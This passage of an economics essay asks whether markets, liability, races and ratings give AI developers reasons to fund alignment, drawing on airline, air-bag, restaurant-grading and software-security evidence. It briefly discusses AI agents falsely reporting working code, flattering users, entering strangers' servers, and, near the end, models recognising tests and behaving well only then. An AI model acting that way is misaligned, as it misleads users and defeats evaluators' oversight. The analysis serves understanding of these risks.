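But the developer would lose money on the training. It can raise its price only to $105 without losing the students, which brings in $5,000 more, less than the training costs. If it gave up the students and charged accountants $190, it would earn $95,000 before paying for the training. So it sells the dishonest version to everyone, even though half of its customers would pay well over their share of the cost to remove the fault.

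Selling two versions partly solves the problem. If the dishonest agent stays at $100 and the honest one costs just under $140, the accountants will choose the honest one. The developer earns about $105,000 after paying for the training, which is $5,000 more than before. But it has a reason to keep the honest agent from the students, even though giving it to them would cost nothing, because selling everyone the honest version at $105 would earn only $90,000.

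AI developers sell several models at different prices and compete with one another, so they are not quite like Spence's monopoly. A rival could also build an agent just for accountants. The argument matters most for faults that are expensive to fix and that only a few customers care about. By the same argument, a developer may spend more on honesty than its average customer would want if the buyers most likely to leave care unusually strongly about it.

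### A disaster too expensive to pay for

Liability is a weaker incentive for safety if a developer has too little money to compensate the victims. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a person or company "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything it legally owes.

Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, the same as in the table. The law makes the developer liable for all of it, so t appears to be 1, and under the spending formula the developer should spend $46 million. But a company with only $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $10 million, t is really 0.01, and it spends nothing. A company with $100 billion would spend $23 million.

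Doubling the damages wouldn't change this, because the developer already stands to lose everything. A high valuation wouldn't do much to cover the damages either. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, but a company that had just caused a trillion-dollar disaster would be worth far less by the time its victims went to court.

One possible remedy is to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance before they do something dangerous. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve precautions but may also shut out companies that can't meet them, including some whose work would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, but otherwise it can make the customer less careful. Insurers would find it hard to observe how carefully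 a company has trained a frontier model.

*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions under which judgment-proof companies take too much care instead of too little. Money a company spends on precautions is money it can't lose to its victims later, so precautions effectively cost it slightly less than their price. With a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, each dollar of precaution costs the company 99.9 cents, a discount that hardly affects its decision. The same paper argues that companies can't overspend for this reason on precautions that only limit the damage from an accident and don't make one less likely.

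### Racing against other developers

In a race, safety costs a developer money and also lowers its chance of winning. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), each developer buys computing power and divides it between making its system more capable and making it safer. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance. A disaster hurts all of them.

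Suppose two developers each put 80 units of computing power into performance and 20 into safety. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning $100 billion. There is a 5 percent chance of a disaster, which would destroy the prize and cost each developer another $50 billion. Each can therefore expect to make $45 billion.

If one of them moves 10 units from safety to performance, its chance of winning rises to 53 percent. Suppose this also raises the chance of disaster to 6 percent. That developer can then expect $46.8 billion, and its careful rival only $41.2 billion. The rival gains by making the same change, which restores its even chance of winning but raises the chance of disaster to 7 percent. Each then expects $43 billion. Both developers would have been better off if neither had moved, and the public faces a higher risk without any say in it.

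Jensen and colleagues find that whether competing developers cut corners on safety depends largely on the safety tax, the performance a developer gives up to make its system safe. With little or no tax, developers stay careful even when they are about equally capable. The researchers suggest self-driving cars might be an example, since few people would buy one that wasn't both safe and good at driving. With a large tax, closely matched developers cut corners, and disasters become less likely if one developer has a big lead and can be careful without falling behind.

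This complicates the earlier conclusion that the market rewards honesty most when the leading products are about equally capable. Close competition also gives each developer a reason to spend less on protection that customers can't see. A market could therefore produce increasingly reliable assistants while developers take greater risks with their next models.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment shows how a rival's behaviour can affect a safety promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem: if a careful developer paused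 while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In the race example, a developer cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, whereas Anthropic argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe. But a company that wants to stay in the race has an obvious interest in believing that its absence would be dangerous, and outsiders can't tell how much that interest influenced the decision.

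In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to provide alone. It had already introduced safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons at what it called reasonable cost. Anthropic thus kept the safeguards it could afford alone and made the more expensive ones depend on other companies.

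Anthropic's new policy kept two commitments to delay development. The company promised to delay as needed if it had a significant lead and couldn't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It also promised to delay if every relevant competitor had strong safety measures and its own were worse. These promises make sense in a race, because a leader can slow down without falling behind and careful developers can slow down together. But neither promise applies in the most dangerous kind of race, when several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

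The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the change as Anthropic giving up on hard commitments, but thought it better to do so openly than to break the old promise quietly. The change made little immediate difference to customers, because the models they were using stayed the same and, according to the new policy, the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

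Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, reports an interview from the same month in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that Anthropic's safety work made it harder to bear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and proposed that developers slow down together so that none of them would lose its commercial advantage. His proposal is essentially a way out of the race example, since both developers do better if neither can cut safety.

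Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. After a few did, the other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. Customers sometimes had a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

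This is a chief executive's account of their own company, but the part about recruits is plausible. AI researchers understand safety practices much better than most customers do, and a developer may lose more when a leading researcher turns it down than when a customer cancels a subscription. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports that the November essay disclosed a training delay. A delay is better evidence than a statement of values because a company usually gives something up by delaying. This one counts against the idea that a developer in a race will never slow down, though it doesn't show how long a company would wait if a rival were about to overtake it.

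### When rivals' faults cancel out

Competition can also protect users when every available system is misaligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user who consults several AI systems, each with its own aims, before making a decision. The user can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned system if some weighted average of the systems' aims is close to the user's own, even when no single system's aims are.

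Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system is built to help the patient recover but also to get the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company has a system, these biases cancel out when averaged.

Some invented scores show when this works. Suppose three companies make drugs A, B and C, and each company's system values a treatment at its benefit to the patient, plus 9 points if the treatment is its sponsor's drug. The patient could also recover by exercising, which no company sells:

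| Treatment | Benefit to the patient | Average of all three systems | Average without company C's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Drug B | 5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Drug C | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Exercise | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With all three systems, each drug gains 3 points, so the average ranks the drugs correctly. If company C has no system, A and B gain 4.5 points each and C gains nothing, so C's drug, the best of the three, comes last. No weighting of the two remaining systems would put C ahead of both rivals. The doctor might still work out the right answer, but Collina and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies.

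Adding more drug companies doesn't solve the harder problem of when to recommend exercise instead of a drug. All of them would rather sell the patient something, so the average favours drug C even when exercise would be better. The condition holds for choosing between drugs but fails for deciding whether to prescribe one. To fix this, someone would have to offer a system with no stake in selling drugs, or one with the opposite bias.

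AI developers may well share biases in the same way. All the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave users more support than opposition, so averaging them would not remove the flattery. Collina and colleagues suggest that alignment failures might be random errors around the right target, in which case some weighted average of many models would probably come close to it. They tested this by rewording one set of instructions 100 times and having a model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under each version. The best weighted mixture was considerably closer to the original judgements than any single version. But rewording instructions produces different errors from building separate models, and developers who use similar data and training methods could all err in the same direction.

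One of the paper's results comes close to how people really buy AI. The user tries all the systems and then uses only the best one, and competition still leads the developers to offer something nearly as good as an aligned system. However, the user has to know how well each system will serve them on average. This is hard to know when the work is a credence good, and no trial period would expose a deceptively aligned system.

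The guarantee also covers only the user's aims, so it does nothing for the neighbour of a restaurant owner who wants false reviews.

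## How alignment compares with safety in other products

People also have to judge the safety of older products such as flights, cars and meals. Economists have measured how much they would pay for that safety, and the results vary widely. American car buyers paid thousands of dollars extra for an early air bag, while airline passengers tend to return within months of a crash.

Five things explain much of the variation: who bears the harm, how soon it shows, whether anyone can trace it to the maker, whether a trusted evaluator reports on quality, and who pays for the damage. Buyers have most reason to pay for safety when a fault hurts them quickly and has an obvious source. When harm is slow or hard to trace, a trusted evaluator can give buyers some of the information they lack. A maker that pays damages has reason to take care even if buyers know nothing about the product's safety.

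| Product | Who bears the harm | When it shows | Traceable to the maker? | Trusted judge? | Who pays for the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Passengers, sometimes people on the ground | At once, but very rarely | Usually | Regulators set minimum standards but don't rank airlines | Mostly the airline's insurers |
| Cars | Occupants, other drivers, pedestrians | In a crash, perhaps years later | Sometimes | Crash testers | Mostly drivers' insurers |
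| Restaurant meals | Diners | Within days | Often not | Health inspectors | Mostly the diner |
| Fresh produce | Whoever eats it | Within days | Often not | Regulators, though US rules exempt many small farms | Mostly whoever eats it |
| Software security | Users and strangers | Months or years later, if ever | Often not | Few | Mostly the victims |
| Online privacy | Shoppers | Months or years later, if ever | Rarely | Few | Mostly the shopper |
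| AI: visible faults | Mostly the user | Within minutes or weeks | Yes | Reviewers and new safety ratings | Mostly the user |
| AI: hidden faults | Users and strangers | Years later, if ever | Rarely | New safety ratings, which a system may fool | Mostly the victims |
| AI: catastrophic risk | Everyone | Perhaps once, too late to switch | Too late to matter | None that can settle the question | Nobody could |

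### What a crash costs an airline

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared American passengers' demand for an airline after an accident with the demand it would normally have expected. They found that accidents had little or no effect on demand before the government deregulated the industry, and they found only weak signs of an effect afterward. The response was this small even though a crash ought to be an easy failure for buyers to punish, because everyone hears about it and knows which airline was flying.

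Insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident, so lost customers are one of the few costs an airline must bear itself. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts the loss in Borenstein and Zimmerman's data at 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand. A study of Taiwan that Savage also reviews found a larger effect, a drop of about 22 percent for two and a half months, or slightly more than half a month's passengers in total.

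Shareholders lost little too. Borenstein and Zimmerman found a statistically significant fall in the airline's share value, but it was small compared with the accident's total cost to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average fall as $4.5 million. Even tripled to allow for inflation, that is less than the value of two lives at $10 million each, and a jet can carry hundreds of people.

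Flying is nevertheless the safest way to travel, so something other than disappointed customers must be keeping it safe. Part of the reason is regulation. Another part, in Savage's model, is that a crash costs the airline money whether or not passengers react. Suppose a crash would cost an airline $300 million and the risk on each flight is one in a million. An inspection that halves the risk saves the airline $150 a flight on average, so it will pay $100 for the inspection even if no passenger knows about it. If the crash would cost everyone affected $2 billion in total, the inspection would be worthwhile overall even at $900, but the airline would skip it at that price.

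Savage also asks why airlines hardly ever advertise that they are safer than their rivals. In theory, two airlines would compete less on price and both earn more if one sold very safe flights at a high price and the other sold less safe flights cheaply. But passengers can't tell mainstream airlines apart on safety. Crashes are so rare that an airline's recent record is a poor guide to its risk, and their causes are often so strange that passengers can't tell whether to blame the airline or bad luck. An airline that paid for extra safety would have trouble charging for it, and mentioning safety might frighten people away from flying altogether.

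Airline passengers might judge safety from things they can see, as a buyer of AI might take small lies as a warning of worse behavior. The evidence that this works for airlines is mixed. Savage cites research on 21 American regional airlines, which found that those with more service complaints also had more safety incidents. The same researchers found no such link among nine major airlines.

Poor information also gives an airline a reason to cheat. It can cut maintenance, keep charging the normal fare, and perhaps go several years before its crash rate visibly rises. Savage notes that an airline close to bankruptcy has the most to gain from this, because it may go out of business before it has to pay for the crashes. A developer is in a similar position if it needs a stronger model this year to survive and the flaws in its weakest safety work would show only in later models.

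### What buyers paid for air bags

Car buyers rewarded safety much more. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, concluded that carmakers offered air bags because customers were willing to pay for them, and that customers became more willing as they heard from friends and the media how air bags performed in real crashes. In surveys, the share of people who said they would pay an extra $500 for an air bag rose from 29 percent in 1990 to 44 percent in 1992.

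*New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012) estimates what car buyers actually paid for air bags. Each car model had no air bags up to a certain year and then had them as standard, so the paper compares used-car prices for the model years just before and just after the change. In 1991, a driver's air bag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to the price, in 2010 dollars.

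That is a reasonable price for the protection. Rohlfs and colleagues found that a driver's air bag prevented roughly 20 deaths a year for every million vehicles on the road. If a life is valued at $10 million, the air bag was worth about $200 a year to its owner, or $2,000 over ten years.

The extra price then fell by between $300 and $1,100 a year and was below zero by the early 2000s. Rohlfs and colleagues attribute the fall to a change in which buyers set the price. When few cars had air bags, the keenest buyers competed for them, but once most cars had them, the price depended on people who cared less. Some of these people apparently wanted to avoid air bags, probably because they distrusted the technology. In 1996 and 1997, newspapers had reported that air bags could endanger young children and short drivers. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that buyers can be willing to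 pay for a safety feature on average even when a large group of them would rather not have it.

Air bags were rare until a federal rule required every new car from the 1990 model year to have either a driver's air bag or automatic seat belts. Chrysler, which moved first among the big American carmakers, said regulation was its main reason. Ford and General Motors said customers wouldn't pay the cost. In 1991 Congress made air bags compulsory, with deadlines later in the decade, and many carmakers then installed them ahead of schedule. This timing complicates the conclusion of Mannering and Winston, who took the spread of air bags as a sign that the market worked efficiently and as a reason to doubt the value of car safety regulation.

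Regulation and demand most plausibly played different roles. The 1990 rule required carmakers to sell some form of automatic protection, and buyers, who strongly preferred air bags to automatic belts, influenced which form carmakers sold. For AI, this suggests that customers may be better at choosing between two ways of meeting a safety standard than at creating the standard.

*Government Failure* (2006), a Brookings book by Clifford Winston that is sceptical of regulation in general, describes research which found that car buyers paid little attention to the US government's crash tests and relied on sources such as trade magazines. They may have been right to, since the same research found that the tests predicted a vehicle's real safety poorly. The tests also ignored the danger that a large sport utility vehicle poses to people in a smaller car. A buyer may still choose the heavier vehicle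 to improve their own chances of surviving a crash, which resembles choosing an AI agent with excellent direct alignment and poor social alignment.

Protecting the buyer can increase the danger to other people. In a 1975 study recounted in the Brookings book, the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers responded to seat belts and padded dashboards by taking more risks, and that the extra pedestrian deaths and other accidents cancelled the whole benefit. Later researchers disputed the size of this effect, though few denied that it exists. Users might similarly give a trusted AI agent more freedom and check it less. If the agent rarely harms its user but still sometimes damages a stranger's server, the stranger could end up worse off.

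### Grades in restaurant windows

Diners can't see the kitchen, and someone who falls ill two days later may not know which meal caused it. Poor restaurant hygiene therefore resembles the faults that AI buyers miss more than a plane crash does. It is also the case in which researchers have studied trusted evaluators most closely.

Los Angeles County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers did not see the results at the door. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. From January 1998 the county gave each restaurant a grade card after its next inspection, and most cities in the county soon made restaurants display the card in the window.

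Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 of these restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. A restaurant that takes $400,000 a year would gain $20,000 in sales by moving from B to A. If half of that goes on food and staff, its owner should be willing to spend up to $10,000 a year to make the move. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent after the cards were introduced.

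Inspectors might have graded more generously once a bad mark could cost a restaurant money, so higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie answered this objection with hospital records. Admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California, a larger drop than customers switching to clean restaurants could explain. Nearly 30 other jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grading.

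The illness result now looks doubtful. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and found that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state a few years before grading began. Illness in Los Angeles was already falling from that peak. Applying Jin and Leslie's method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, produced almost the same apparent effect.

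In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the fall was clear only in comparison with the centre and north of the state, and was not statistically significant in comparison with the rest of the south. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but if the effect spreads to every good comparison group, the data can't show that it exists.

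Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers responded to the cards still stands. The evidence that restaurants became safer is weaker, because Jin and Leslie relied on the hospital data to rule out generous grading. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) offers some support, reporting that the city's salmonella rate fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state after it introduced grades. But this again compares one city with its surroundings, and something else may have changed there at the same time.

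Customers also respond to how a judge presents its results. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent, relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second. A ratings table for AI models, such as Gray Swan's, might affect more purchases if a warning appeared on the page where a firm chooses its model.

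Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that even before grade cards, belonging to a chain or having many repeat customers gave restaurants a reason to stay clean. But franchisees tended to free ride on their chain's reputation, and grade cards still improved hygiene significantly. A small firm that builds a travel chatbot on a famous company's model has a similar temptation to free ride, since customers may trust the chatbot because of the model's name.

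Shoppers also say they would pay for food safety they can't see. *How Do Preference and Perception of Risks Affect Willingness-To-Pay for Food Safety?* (Huang, Etienne and Sant'Anna) surveyed 514 Americans who did their household's grocery shopping. Respondents chose between heads of local lettuce that differed in price, packaging, place of sale and washing. On average they would pay $1.46 more for lettuce that had gone through a "3-step wash", two dips in water and one in an antimicrobial solution.

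This is a large amount, since the lettuces in the survey cost between $1.50 and $3.00, and it probably overstates what shoppers would actually pay. The choices were hypothetical, the survey took place in August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers had just explained with pictures how well the washing worked. In a shop, a buyer would see an unfamiliar phrase on a label and might not believe it. The result still suggests that people will value an invisible safety feature highly if someone they trust explains it and they benefit from it themselves. Respondents who knew less about foodborne illness were willing to pay more, so the figure also reflects how worried people were, which may not match the risk.

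### Software and personal data

Software security is a less encouraging precedent. Buyers can't tell whether a program has exploitable holes, and in 2001 the security researcher Ross Anderson applied Akerlof's argument about used cars to this market. He reasoned that companies that rush an insecure product to market will beat those that take more care.

Strangers also bear part of the loss, because attackers can use one person's hacked computer to attack someone else. Anderson observed that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers but wouldn't spend even $1 to stop those computers from being used against a large company. Anderson and Tyler Moore later argued that systems tend to fail when the people who guard them don't suffer from the failure. The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern, since the company that could have contained the agents was not the one whose servers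 they entered.

Online privacy shows that a clear label can help even in this kind of market. Few shoppers read privacy policies, so a shop gains little by having a good one. Janice Tsai and colleagues built a shopping search engine that rated each shop's privacy policy with a simple symbol, and asked people to buy products with their own money. Those who saw the ratings tended to choose shops with better privacy and paid about 60 cents more on a purchase of around $15.

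That premium is small, but it is more convincing than the $1.46 for lettuce because it came from real purchases. It also depended on the label being accurate. Privacy policies are public, so anyone can read and rate them, whereas nobody can read a model's aims. This kind of privacy also mostly benefits the shopper, so the experiment gives little reason to expect customers to pay to avoid faults that hurt only other people.

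### Paying for other people's safety

Researchers have often found that people will pay more for safety that benefits only themselves than for safety that everyone shares. These comparisons can be misleading because the products differ. Someone who would pay more for an air bag than for a safer road may simply be more confident that the air bag will work.

Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024), in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, tried to solve this by asking about similar measures in a private and a public version. The team, based at Örebro University, surveyed 2,667 Swedes about ways to protect cyclists and pedestrians. The private version of better lighting, for example, was a brighter light for one's own bicycle, helmet or clothes, and the public version was better lighting on cycle paths. People would buy the private version themselves, and a tax shared equally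 by all taxpayers would pay for the public one. These are the average amounts they offered for halving the risk of an accident:

| Measure | Private version, kronor a month | Public version, kronor a month |
|---|---|---|
| Better lighting | 18.82 | 12.92 |
| Protection against slipping on ice | 18.41 | 11.81 |
| A phone app that warns approaching cars | 7.86 | 10.77 |

For lighting and protection against ice, respondents would pay about 50% more for the private version than for the public one. This fits a selfish buyer, but they would still pay a substantial amount for the public version, partly because they use the paths too and partly because everyone would have to pay the tax, so nobody could free ride. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people would vote on a shared safety measure than of how they would shop for one.

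The app reversed the pattern. More than half of respondents would pay nothing for the private app, and Andersson Järnberg and colleagues suspect that people trusted an app from the authorities more than one from a company. The reversal disappeared when the researchers left out people who refused to pay because, for example, they thought taxes were too high or doubted that the app would work, so it may reflect distrust more than public spirit. A safety feature in an AI product is also new technology, and its buyers may be just as doubtful.

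In the same survey, the researchers told half the respondents that the measures would cut the risk of an accident by 50 percent and the other half that they would cut it by 10 percent. The two groups offered statistically indistinguishable amounts. They may have been showing approval of better lights without putting a value on the number of accidents prevented.

If AI customers think the same way, a developer that halves the rate of serious faults can charge no more than one that cuts it by a tenth, so it has little reason to make the larger, harder cut. Surveys in which people say they would pay for "safer AI" should also be read warily, because people may give the same answer however much safer the AI becomes.

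Labels that promise a benefit to others sometimes increase sales. In the late 1980s, Americans learned that fishing boats were killing dolphins while catching tuna. Campaigners called for a boycott, and in April 1990 the three largest canners announced that they would label their tuna "dolphin safe". The Brookings book cites a study that found that the labels increased canned tuna's market share. The labeled tuna was no better for customers to eat, so they were rewarding companies for protecting dolphins.

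Dolphin-safe tuna was also an unusually easy case. The victims were popular animals, the two-word label was easy to understand, and a law passed the same year required an observer on the boat to verify the claim. A higher market share also doesn't show how much more shoppers would have paid per can. ESG ratings are harder to picture because they combine many kinds of conduct into one score. Better-rated firms sell more locally, but they may also have better products or more popular brands, so the link doesn't show what customers would pay for the rating itself.

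Respondents to the German survey of AI assistants hardly cared about energy use, which fits this pattern. The evidence suggests that buyers will pay something for benefits to others if the cause is vivid and the cost is low. A developer that stops its image generator from making fake intimate pictures might win customers, because everyone can understand who this protects.

### The closest match for each kind of AI fault

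Visible AI faults, such as a coding agent's false report that a program works, are most like the lack of an air bag. In both cases, the buyer bears most of the harm and can learn about it from other people's experience. AI buyers can also learn more easily from their own experience, because most drivers never see their air bag open, while a programmer may catch an agent's false report on the first day. We should therefore expect demand for reliable agents to grow as stories about failures spread, and developers to respond.

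The comparison between alignment and air bags is weaker when customers like the flaw. Many users enjoy a chatbot's flattery, whereas hardly anyone enjoyed being unprotected in a crash, even though some drivers distrusted air bags. Air bags also made cars safer without making them much worse at anything else, while a buyer who wants an honest AI agent may have to accept one that finishes fewer tasks.

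Hidden faults in AI systems are more like security holes in software, or dirty restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles before 1998. Diners couldn't reward a clean kitchen until the county showed them the inspectors' scores. After that, an A grade raised a restaurant's sales by about 5 percent. If safety ratings have a similar effect on AI companies, the incentive will be useful, but 5 percent of sales wouldn't persuade a developer to give up a large lead in capability.

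Testing an AI model differs from inspecting a restaurant because the model can recognise a test and act differently as a result. A cook may scrub the kitchen when an inspector walks in, which is one reason to arrive unannounced, but the bacteria in the food don't respond to being inspected.

Other products have cheated on tests only because people designed them to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. Because engineers had written that software, investigators could look for it and the company could be punished for its staff's decision. During training, a model might learn to cheat on tests without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing about it. If the model cheated to protect its own aims, it would be the first product to do so.

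Testing is a less reliable way to establish that a product is safe when the product can recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a type of air bag fails to open one time in 100. It would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so 300 passes are good evidence that the true failure rate is lower. Suppose instead that an AI agent falsifies its work on one task in 100, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly on those. Only about 30 of the 300 tests would then show how it normally behaves, and it would have about a 74 percent chance of passing all 300.

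Testers could respond by making tests harder to tell apart from ordinary work, or by studying the model's internal workings instead of its behaviour. Neither method has an equivalent in the history of crash tests or grade cards, so their success is only partly reassuring.

The closest comparison for catastrophic risk is public lighting on Swedish cycle paths. Like a lower risk of catastrophe, the lighting is a public good, and people seem willing to contribute if everyone else must too. But the Swedish respondents could read that a measure would cut serious accidents in a city of 10,000 people from 20 a year to 10, and no one can produce such figures for a catastrophe that has never happened.

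After a crash in Taiwan, demand for other airlines also fell temporarily, by about 5 percent, which gave each airline a small stake in its rivals' safety. A serious but survivable AI disaster could likewise scare customers away from every developer, including the careful ones. That risk would give careful companies a selfish reason to support rules for careless ones before a disaster happened. But it would not prevent a catastrophe that came without warning. Aviation became safe because people investigated crashes and learned from them, and an AI catastrophe might leave too few people alive to do the same.
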